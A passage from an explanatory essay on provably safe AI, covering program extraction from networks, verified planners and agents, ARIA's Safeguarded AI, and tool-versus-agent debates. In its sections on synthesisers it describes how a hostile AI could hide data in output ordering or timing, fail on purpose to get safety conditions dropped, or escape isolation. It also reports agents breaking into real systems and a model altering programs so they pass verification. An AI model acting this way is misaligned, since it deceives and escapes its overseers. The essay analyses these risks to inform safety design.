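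2. Simplify it. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS rewrites the hidden state in the simplest equivalent form it can find. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Turn it into a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a limited number of states. For binary addition, the 10,000 hidden states that Michaud and colleagues plotted fell into four tight clusters. Two bits have four possible values, so MIPS labels each cluster with a pair of bits and tabulates which pair follows which.
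4. Find a short formula that reproduces each table, and insert the formulas into a Python loop.

In the addition network, one bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry. The extracted program adds binary numbers by the same method schoolchildren use in base ten. If b is the carry and c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program outputs 1 when an odd number of b, c and d are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 when at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, it reads their binary digits from the right, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first step outputs 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the third outputs 1. The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4 written from the right.

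For other tasks, the hidden states represent whole numbers. If they lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. MIPS therefore subtracts 0.2 from each value, divides by 1.5, and continues with 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The simplification step makes the resulting programs much easier to read. When the task was to add the last five numbers in a list, the simplified network became a program that stores five numbers and adds them up. Without simplification, the program started with constants such as 198, −11 and 483 and used five tangled equations to compute the same sums.

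Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that each turn one or two short lists into another, and MIPS solved 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in January 2024, solved 30 when asked to work out the rule from an example and write it in Python.

| Solved by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both | 19 |
| MIPS only | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo only | 11 |
| Neither | 19 |

Only MIPS recovered binary addition and the motion of an object under gravity or on a spring. GPT-4 Turbo recovered a program that returns the largest number seen so far, but MIPS did not.

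The two scores measure different abilities. GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-item lists in each of three attempts, whereas each network trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues also dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. They presented the comparison as evidence that MIPS can solve some problems that a language model can't, which it was at the time, and said the benchmark could never show MIPS to be better overall.

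Some failures came from noise. No exact formula fits a table with a few wrong entries, although a person might still guess the rule. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information in continuous variables, so it was not a finite-state machine. Labelling clusters also scales badly, because MIPS tries every possible assignment of bits. Four clusters allow 24 assignments, eight allow 40,320, and sixteen allow about 2 × 10^13. This may be one reason MIPS could work out whether the last three bits contained an odd number of ones but failed with the last four.

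A more basic limitation is that all 62 tasks are easy to describe. In the Dafny proof about binary addition, MIPS supplied the program, but people already had the specification. If a future version extracted readable code from a face recogniser, people could prove that the code behaved exactly like the network, and they might spot a strange rule in it, but they would still have no definition of "shows Ada" against which to prove the code correct.

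### Does a smarter network know more that it can tell?

The networks in the MIPS experiments were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state. Researchers have traced parts of the computation in much larger networks. In 2025, a team at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. That explains one behaviour of the model, but the explanation can't be run in place of the network. According to the summary on FAR.AI's page *David A. Dalrymple (davidad)*, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review from January 2025, found that the field still needed better methods and better ways of applying them to specific goals.

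Tegmark expects the networks themselves to help, because he conjectures that a more intelligent network can export a larger share of its knowledge as code. As an analogy, he notes that cats can't write code, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into Python.

The analogy shows that one intelligent species can export some of its knowledge, but not that the share keeps rising. Suppose a network has 1,000 skills and can write 100 of them as code, while its successor has 10,000 skills and can write 500. The successor exports five times as much, but the share falls from 10% to 5%. Comparisons among people also give little reason to expect a rising share. A brilliant physicist can write down the laws of motion, but is no better than a child at explaining how to recognise a grandmother.

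Language models have become better at writing programs, including programs with proofs. Most of that progress is on tasks that people can already specify. A model that writes a sorting routine may be drawing on the many sorting routines in its training data rather than on any insight into its own workings. A fairer test would take tasks that a model performs well without writing code, ask it to write an ordinary program for each, and measure how often the program does as well as the model. Repeating the test with successive models would show whether that proportion was growing. The programs would have to work without a neural network, since the obvious way to write a face recogniser is to write code that trains one.

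If the conjecture is true, a superintelligent system might write out everything it knows about faces in ten million lines of clear code, but the code wouldn't have a specification. The code might also arrive too late. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this kind of export may require human-level AI, and they note that some researchers think safety is needed sooner.

### Planners that always succeed

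A language model can skip the extraction step when people can describe the task's rules. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this can go. Ordinary planning software finds a sequence of actions for one problem, while a generalised planner is a program that can solve every problem of a given kind.

In one example, a man has to tighten some loose nuts at a gate. He starts in a shed and follows a one-way path to the gate, passing several places where spanners lie. Each spanner works only once. The planner's strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one on each nut, which works for any number of nuts.

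Earlier systems had language models write such planners in Python, and one of them solved every test problem in 14 kinds of task. People still had to analyse the planners by hand to establish that they would solve the untested problems too. Stein and colleagues automated that step. Software translates the rules of the task into Lean, a language model writes the planner, and the model then proves a theorem:

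for every starting state s and goal g, if (s, g) is a valid problem, then every action in the plan is possible when its turn comes, and the plan ends in a state that satisfies g.

Researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a planner and a valid proof for 12 of 13 standard kinds of task. Earlier automatic proofs covered only much simpler cases, such as delivering packages with a single vehicle.

People still had to say what counts as a valid problem and which facts stay true throughout. In the spanner task, the definition of a valid problem must guarantee at least as many usable spanners as loose nuts. Without that condition, some problems would have no solution and the theorem would be false.

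MIPS starts with a network that has learned from examples and looks for the rule inside it, whereas Stein and colleagues start with the rules and never train a network on the task. The success of their planners is good evidence that language models can produce verified programs for varied problems whose rules people can write down. It is little evidence that they can do the same for recognizing faces or understanding sentences, because we lack the rules for those tasks. The rules of the spanner task also simplify the world by leaving out spanners that slip and nuts that rust.

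### Specifying the consequences

The second proposed way round the problem accepts that nobody can specify what a learned system should output and specifies what may happen as a result. Dalrymple argues that statements about a system's inputs and outputs can't express any physical kind of safety, because harm happens in the surroundings. A specification of safety therefore needs a mathematical description of those surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper whose lead author was Dalrymple and whose other authors included Tegmark, builds on this idea. It combines three parts:

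- The world model describes how the surroundings may behave and how they respond to the system's actions.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable in that model, often as a limit on the probability of harm.
- The verifier checks a proof, or other quantitative evidence, that the system meets the specification in the model.

Suppose a learned controller runs the pump that fills a water tank 10 metres deep. According to the world model, the pump can raise the water by at most 1 metre an hour, and customers' use can only lower it. The safety specification is that the water never rises above 10 metres. Engineers add a rule that the pump may run during an hour only if the water is at 9 metres or less when that hour begins.

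If the water is at or below 9 metres at the start of the hour, it ends the hour at or below 10. If it starts above 9 metres, the pump stays off and the water can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 10 metres therefore never overflows, whatever the controller commands. This proof doesn't require anyone to define good pumping or understand the network.

Guarantees about real systems usually need to include probabilities. Dalrymple wants a guarantee of the form "for every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p". He uses the term "gatekeeper" for a safeguard that lets an AI system act only within such guarantees.

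This approach avoids defining the right output, but the proof still depends on how sensor readings relate to the world. If the tank's gauge may read up to 0.1 metres too low, the engineers can lower the limit from 9 metres to 8.9, and the proof still works. A self-driving car's specification might be that it never hits a pedestrian. The world model contains the pedestrian's position, but the car receives only pictures, so somebody has to define how the pictures relate to pedestrians. That definition is missing, just as it is for "shows Ada". Engineers can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians on recorded streets, but the result applies only to sufficiently similar streets.

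### What ARIA's programme has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple originally planned to show that a gatekeeper could improve on existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped success would persuade the world to use frontier AI only behind safeguards of this kind.

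In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning, and ARIA put the money into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the required abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that the physical demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to general chat access, but that progress had disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI from the public.

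Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple became a technical advisor. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he explains why he has turned from formal verification to a different approach to alignment.

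The programme has so far produced mostly groundwork. Its theorists are developing languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result as a single definition the length of a dissertation. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann's thesis still presents demonstrations on consequential systems as a goal.

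Some research proves properties of learned controllers. Suppose a neural network must bring a machine's error x back to zero. If someone proves that every step reduces x² to at most a quarter of its previous value, the error must shrink toward zero, even if nobody understands the network's calculations. A quantity like x² is called a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, an AI can learn a suitable function by trial and error, and checking the function is much easier than finding it. The proof still requires an equation for how the machine responds to the controller.

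The newest funding is for software. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* advertises £20 million for three to six teams to build security-critical programs with machine-checked proofs. Other experts will then try to break the programs. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It could prevent a great deal of harm, and its world model would mostly describe other software.

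ARIA says it moved from power grids to firewalls because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. The move is therefore weak evidence about whether modelling the physical world is too hard for the original plan to have worked. The programme's work is also now less likely to test this.

### Dickson's objections

In 2024, Andrew Dickson set out the most detailed case against relying on world models, in response to Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple. He accepts that formal verification makes software more reliable, but objects that a proof applies to symbols, which only roughly approximate a physical system.

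Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail. The tool offered no guarantee about the parachute, the terrain or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave most of the risk in place.

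Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve people, who are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

A simulation also needs data about its starting point. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain at the same level of detail would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and measurements. On this view, strong guarantees about the physical world would arrive, if at all, only with AI that is already far beyond human experts.

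Even a perfect proof might describe the wrong machine. A buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check the proof that comes with it, but can't easily check that the machine's wiring matches the proof. Ammann's thesis lists this among the programme's open problems, since other people need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI pointed out that they had never promised certainty, since the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson replied, correctly, that a loose limit is of little use against an attacker. If a synthesiser had a 1% chance of producing a pathogen each time someone tried to trick it, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

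### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed with many of Dickson's specific points but rejected the conclusion. He mainly argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove. He added that they shouldn't expose the public to systems whose safety they can't establish.

He also disputed the idea that a guarantee requires a full simulation. Consider a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point, v its velocity and a its acceleration, then ma = −kx. Its energy is

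E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The rate at which E changes is v(ma + kx), which is zero because ma = −kx. The energy therefore never changes, and x can never exceed √(2E/k). This argument proves that the limit holds at all future times without calculating the weight's position at any of them. The limit still holds with friction, which only removes energy, but not if a child pushes the weight.

Dickson's argument from the computation that simulation requires is therefore too strong as a general claim. Engineers know simple quantities that limit what springs, circuits and some aircraft can do. But nobody knows one for a new virus in a human body, so his argument still holds for that example.

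Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesisers refuse to make any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that has approved it. The machine then has to check only whether the signature is valid, which is a precise mathematical question, rather than whether the sequence is dangerous. Tamper-resistant hardware could delete the machine's keys if somebody tried to get round the check.

This is an improvement on selling synthesisers with no controls, and it doesn't require simulating a body. But the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing the authority hasn't approved. People would still have to decide which sequences to approve, and for new research Omohundro suggests a committee. They would exercise judgement when approving each sequence instead of each time the machine is used, which may be slower but is easier to supervise.

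His other main example was bridge design. Engineers have detailed rules for safe bridges, so an AI could supply a proof that its design follows them all. One critic replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a weakness that the rules don't mention. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary and would need to become much stricter. He also conceded that proofs can't prevent physical failures, only limit their probability and the damage they do, provided the models are good enough.

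Another critic argued that people can often prove a program does what they want on every input, but that proving it never harms anything else is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The proof would have to include every system the program might contact. Omohundro prefers to harden those other systems as well, which is sensible but would mean rebuilding most of the world's infrastructure.

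Since 2024, AI has become much better at finding proofs, as Omohundro predicted. This makes his designs easier to verify but doesn't provide the missing models, which Dickson had identified as the harder part.

### What redesign can reach

Omohundro's reply works best when engineers control the mechanism, simple sensors can measure what matters, and the system can safely stop or refuse when in doubt. The water tank meets all three conditions. Rain would invalidate its world model, but the engineers could change the tank so that the proof holds, by adding a roof or an overflow pipe that carries water away faster than the pump and the rain can supply it.

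Such designs have worked outside the laboratory. Ammann points to HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. Researchers also verified parts of ACAS X, a collision-warning system for aircraft, using a simplified model of flight. They assumed aircraft respond correctly to the warnings and have no mechanical faults.

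Redesigning a system can sometimes remove the need for perception. An office that uses face recognition to admit employees could instead give them cards that contain secret keys. The lock would then have an exact specification, although a stolen card would also open it. A train on a fenced track has less need to recognise pedestrians than a car in a city. Travellers who need only a few hundred fixed phrases could use a phrasebook that human translators have checked, and a program could be proved to return the right entry.

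In each case, people give up some flexibility to get a task they can specify. The phrasebook can't translate a letter, and the train can't stop at someone's house. Other tasks can't be narrowed this way. Tumours don't carry signatures that a program could check, and a translator has to translate whatever the author wrote. Engineers can still put verified software around a learned system, for example to keep patients' records private or to send uncertain cases to a doctor, but the learned system or a person would still have to judge whether a shadow on a lung is a tumour.

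## Whether the result stays narrow and without agency

Suppose engineers can specify a task, such as sorting a mailbox by date, and an AI has written a program for it with a valid proof. Under the proposal, people could then use the program without relying on a general agent. This requires the program itself to be narrow and the system that wrote it, which may be far more general, to be kept somewhere safe.

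### What a proof can limit

The postcondition for sorting covers only how the output relates to the input. A program could email a user's whole mailbox to a stranger and still satisfy the postcondition, as long as it returned a sorted list. To rule this out, engineers have to specify what the program may do while it runs.

A specification can limit a program's memory, for example to twice the size of the input. It can also limit running time. A limit of a million steps for sorting a thousand messages excludes a program that tries every ordering. Finally, it can limit the requests a program makes to the operating system, which an ordinary program relies on to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. If a proof shows that the sorting program reads one file, writes another and makes no other request, the program can't email anybody, provided the operating system works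 as modelled.

Many programs may satisfy even a careful specification, and the synthesiser chooses which one to write. An ordinary specification for sorting messages by date allows ten messages with the same date to appear in any of 3,628,800 orders. A hostile synthesiser could write a program that finds a six-digit security code in the mailbox and encodes it in the order of those ten messages, revealing it to anyone who later sees the list. Requiring a stable sort would prevent this, because each mailbox would then have only one correct output. The program might still leak the code through small changes in its running time, so engineers would have to specify its timing too.

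These limits don't keep a language model out of the program if they are generous. A simple cap on the program's size would help, combined with a ban on contacting other programs or computers. A model with a billion weights takes up about 500 megabytes even at four bits per weight, so it wouldn't fit in a 10-megabyte program, and the ban would stop the program from using a model stored elsewhere. Checking the size of a file doesn't require a proof. But verification doesn't require these rules, so people have to decide to impose them.

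### Verified agents

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, show how far a verified program can be from a narrow one. Their system writes agents and proves that they obey fixed rules. A language model, the planner, writes a program in Dafny, and this program calls a language model while it runs. Nobody can predict everything that model will output, so SEVerA puts a guard around each call:

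1. The planner writes a contract, which is a condition that the model's answer must meet.
2. When the program runs, the model has up to five attempts. Ordinary code checks each answer against the contract and tells the model which conditions it broke.
3. If all five attempts fail, a simple fallback program supplies the answer. Dafny has already proved that the fallback always meets the contract.

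Every answer has either passed the check or come from the fallback. The contract holds even if the model outputs nonsense or somebody retrains it, so Dafny can verify the whole program without analyzing the model's weights.

In one task, the agent has to add hints such as loop invariants to a Dafny program without otherwise changing it. The fallback returns the original program, which obeys the rule but is usually useless. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in 8.1% of its answers on one benchmark, sometimes by altering the program so that it would verify.

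Another test simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer, uses the company's software tools, and has to follow policies on matters such as refunds. Every agent in this table used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Agent-C is an earlier, hand-written design that enforces the same policies.

| Agent | Shop: requests resolved | Shop: conversations breaking a policy | Airline: requests resolved | Airline: conversations breaking a policy |
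|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without the rules | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

SEVerA's agents never broke a policy and resolved the most requests. On the airline task, they also did better than Agent-C with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resolved 47.3% of requests. But that test had only 38 conversations, so the lead was about two conversations.

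The agents still failed nearly half the customers. The specification covers each use of a tool but doesn't require the agent to solve the customer's problem, so an agent that never used a tool would satisfy it. Banerjee and colleagues note that many programs that meet a specification are "safe but ineffective".

These verified programs are agents that hold conversations and decide what to do next, relying on a language model for much of that. They are fairly narrow only because the company gave them few tools. Dafny checks that each program eventually stops, but the specification doesn't limit how often the program calls the model or how long it runs, a limitation Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. With a stronger model and more tools, the same method could produce a verified agent that manages a company's computers. A buyer who wants to avoid general agents therefore has to check what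 the program contains as well as whether it has been verified.

### The general system in the laboratory

People could ban language models from deployed programs, but they would still need something to write those programs, and today that is usually a general-purpose model working as an agent. General coding agents achieved the best results on Vero and CLEVER, and Aria runs on Claude. Critics can object that the proposal still relies on general-purpose AI, only in development instead of in use. If general agents are dangerous, a developer who builds one to write safe programs takes on much of that danger before having any safe programs.

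Tegmark and Omohundro concede that export may need human-level AI, because humans are the only species that can explain fairly well, in symbols, how they perform some tasks. In that case, export would work only after somebody had built AGI.

A second AI that examined the first one's network wouldn't need to introspect, but it would have to understand large, unfamiliar networks. Nobody knows how general it would need to be to do that. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern raises a similar difficulty for any safe tool, since building it might first require another AI that is dangerous.

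An agent can do harm even if it is kept in the laboratory. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into real computer systems outside the tests.

### Accepting only checked programs

A synthesiser may still need much less trust than a deployed agent with the same abilities, because people can reject everything it produces except programs that pass the checker.

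A company could use the same model to run its payroll either as an agent or as a synthesiser. As an agent, the model reads messages, works out what each employee is owed and sends the money, and it could make a mistake or cheat in any month. If the company uses it as a synthesiser, the model receives a specification of the payroll rules and submits a program with a proof that the program meets the specification. Once the checker accepts the proof, the program runs the payroll without the model, and the company has to trust the model only for choices the specification leaves open.

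This reply assumes that the synthesiser can affect the world only through the checked program. Current synthesisers also run code, search libraries and write explanations for their users, and a hostile one could exploit any of these. A laboratory could put the synthesiser on an isolated computer with its own copy of the libraries, and delete everything it wrote except the program and the proof. But the synthesiser could still influence people by deliberately failing. If it failed whenever a specification included a certain safety condition, engineers might conclude that the condition was impossible to meet and remove it.

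The checker and the isolated computer would also have to withstand attacks by an expert programmer, and the specification would have to exclude every harmful program. These conditions are demanding, but engineers can work on them without knowing the synthesiser's goals.

Restricting the owner to using the synthesiser only to write programs is harder to enforce. A model that can write a verified payroll system can probably also answer email, do research and break into computers. Its owner would have to keep turning down profitable uses and prevent thieves from copying the model and using it as they liked.

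### A specialised synthesiser

A less general synthesiser would be less tempting to misuse. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to narrow an AI's knowledge, which are to train it on limited data for one task or to "distil" it from a general model by training it to imitate that model on the task. Developers can also restrict its actions. A synthesiser that had learned only about code, specifications and proofs would know little about people or politics, so it would probably be bad at manipulation.

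It is unclear whether a narrow system could do the work. Older synthesis tools are narrow, but most can handle only small programs. Banerjee and colleagues add that these tools can't use descriptions in ordinary language and may waste a lot of time testing irrelevant candidate programs. The inability to use ordinary language matters less when a person has already written the formal specification, and an AI that can't read English would also be harder to misuse.

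Results with smaller models are mixed. Egolf and Tripakis did well on short tasks by combining a smaller model with symbolic search, but in Yao's experiments GPT-5.4-mini solved far fewer tasks than the full GPT-5.4. Both of Yao's models were general-purpose, so the comparison shows that a stronger model helps, but not whether a large model trained only for verification could match GPT-5.4.

Specialisation would also not remove one of the most relevant dangers. A good synthesiser has to be an excellent programmer, and it would need the same skill to find a bug in the checker or escape from an isolated computer. Bengio and colleagues include programming among the abilities that could make a rogue AI dangerous. They think people might be able to operate narrow agents safely, but warn that such agents could work together against their users.

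### Many narrow services

A synthesiser and its programs might be general in combination even if each were narrow. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, sees this as a reason for optimism. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform some kind of task. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI can do that too, including interpreting a client's request, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, testing the result and monitoring it in use. If no existing service can meet a request, the development services create one. The collection can then do almost anything, although no single system in it has to pursue broad goals of its own.

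Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can speed up every human task, it can speed up AI research. Many separate tools would do this work, so no agent would need to rewrite itself. The finished services would stay fixed while people used them, and developers could test them thoroughly beforehand.

Verified program synthesis fits Drexler's account well. The synthesiser is a development service, the deployed programs are its products, and the checker adds a test that the account doesn't require. Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation, which can use vast knowledge of the world without planning anything beyond the current text. But nobody can write a complete formal specification for translation, so verified synthesis can't provide it. Drexler's account covers more tasks because it doesn't require specifications, but it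 also lacks the proof that a program meets its specification.

Whether several narrow programs form an agent depends on who or what chooses the next step. Suppose three verified programs search for flights, compare prices and pay for tickets. If a traveller runs them one at a time, the traveller makes the decisions. If a fourth program always runs them in the same order, the combination is still a fixed procedure. If a language model runs them after the instruction "organise my year", the combination is an agent with reliable parts. A proof might guarantee that no payment exceeds the price of the ticket, but the agent could still book far more trips than the traveller wanted.

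In his 2019 report, Drexler acknowledges that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to develop, and he calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. Language models have made this more urgent. A single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, whereas in 2019 it was natural to imagine a separate specialised system behind each service. A developer can also make that model an agent by running it in a loop with some tools.

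Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a range of services rather than as an independent agent. However, the issue's subtitle, "My agents are working. Are yours?", refers to agents already in use. In his more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler still maintains that people can direct even superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without agents that pursue their own agendas.

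### Why agents may outcompete tools

Gwern argues that people will prefer agents to tools because agents act faster and may also become more intelligent.

When an AI tool advises a person who then makes the decision, the time the person takes limits how much the AI can speed things up. If the person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves but later mainly picked from the computers' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

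Verified programs partly avoid the delay of waiting for human approval because they can act without it, as when a payroll program sends money. But people must first write the specification, and the time this takes limits how much synthesis can speed up a project. If a project takes ten weeks and the specification takes three of them, even an instant synthesiser can only reduce the total to three weeks. A competitor who gives an agent a vague request can start the same day.

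Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act when that helps and otherwise behave as a tool. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is useful, and it leaves out cost and safety. A general agent can't sort a list more correctly than a verified program, and it will probably take longer and cost more. A sensible agent would call the verified program, so companies may well sell agents that use verified tools.

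The argument about intelligence is a more serious problem for the proposal. An agent can decide which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to work on a difficult question. Similarly, statisticians who adapt an experiment to its early results can often stop after collecting a fraction of the data that a fixed design would need. Agency seems to help with synthesis too, since GPT-5.4 did far better in Yao's experiments when it worked as an agent. The best synthesiser is therefore likely to be an agent, even if the programs it writes are not.

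The short forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that even a tool that only makes plans may recommend using an agent. If someone asks it how best to use their money and influence, the best plan may be to let the AI do the work, because the AI is another valuable resource they control. Similarly, in program synthesis, if the specification is to earn as much money as possible, the best program may be one that calls the synthesiser to make every decision. Engineers could prevent this by limiting the program's calls, but the program would probably earn less.

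### Scientist AI

An AI can become intelligent without acting. Language models learn a great deal by predicting a fixed collection of text. Bengio and colleagues want to build on this kind of learning and leave out agency.

They describe three components of agency: available actions, pursuit of goals, and intelligence. They argue that the main dangers of losing control of an AI arise only when it has all three, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that learns only to estimate the chance of rain has no preference about the weather.

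Scientist AI is a proposed system that produces theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. If several theories remain plausible, the system should give an uncertain answer rather than commit to one.

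LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio co-leads, is developing the idea. Its *The Case for Scientist AI* describes two precautions in training. The first is to label the data so that the system can distinguish "this is true" from "somebody wrote that this is true". It can then learn from people's statements without imitating their goals. The second is never to reward the system for the consequences of its answers. A footballer who predicts that his team will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly. LawZero's predictor learns only from how well its probabilities match a fixed set of data, so training doesn't reward it for influencing events.

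The predictor also helps to check its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the system estimates the chance that answering would lead to harm and compares it with the chance of harm if it gave no answer. If the estimated chance of harm from answering is 30%, which is far too high for a toxin, the system withholds the prediction.

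Unlike a proof checker, this safeguard can respond to harms that nobody has defined in a formal language, but it relies on an estimate that could be wrong. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. According to the argument, the predictor could cause serious harm only by giving dishonest answers in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would encourage that. The argument depends on assumptions, which LawZero has proposed experiments to test. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor.

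The last exception matters because LawZero is already working on agentic extensions. It wants to put the agency in separate code that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues also admit that a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do and acting on the answers.

A predictor of this kind might make a safer synthesiser. A simple search program could propose pieces of code and use the predictor to estimate how likely each was to lead to a correct solution. The checker would test the finished program as usual. Egolf and Tripakis's method already uses a language model's probabilities similarly. This design would remove the need for a general agent in the laboratory, but their success on short functions is little evidence that the method could compete with agents on large programs.

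### Who would accept the restriction

AI companies already sell general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, says they do so because it makes business sense and their users want agents. It also argues that training AI to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. Drexler thought companies would have little reason to build agents that rewrite themselves, since AI services could provide the same benefits. He may still be right about such agents, but AI services haven't kept companies from building general ones.

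Some customers will choose verified programs voluntarily, as Signal and Microsoft did for cryptography. But a manager who wants help with whatever arrives in the inbox has no specification to offer and will probably buy an agent.

Proponents therefore want rules as well as better technology. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply them first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the suppliers those factories depend on. Governments could also use control over chips to slow the development of the most powerful AI. Requiring proof before sale would give companies a reason to invest in safety research. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the rule because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

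The effect of such a rule would depend on what companies had to prove. Requiring a full proof of correct behaviour would ban today's language models and most of the AI products that people use, so few governments would agree to it. If the rule required proof of only a few simple properties, a company could put a general agent inside a verified wrapper, much as SEVerA does, and keep selling it. An intermediate standard could still prevent particular disasters, such as unauthorised access to a laboratory's equipment, but it wouldn't replace agents with narrow programs.

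The rule would also have to work across borders and cover the many powerful chips that people already own. Bengio and colleagues say that technology can't solve these problems alone, and they call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. They recognise that other companies may build agents despite the risks, so they also designed Scientist AI to act as a guard on those agents. Gwern expects that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places, but that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

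A strict rule that hardware run only proven code would also block the synthesiser, which is a neural network that needs powerful chips and that nobody can prove is safe. Governments would have to exempt the laboratories that write the verified programs. Those few organisations would then be the only ones allowed to run the most capable general agents, and everyone else would have to trust them to use the agents only for writing programs.
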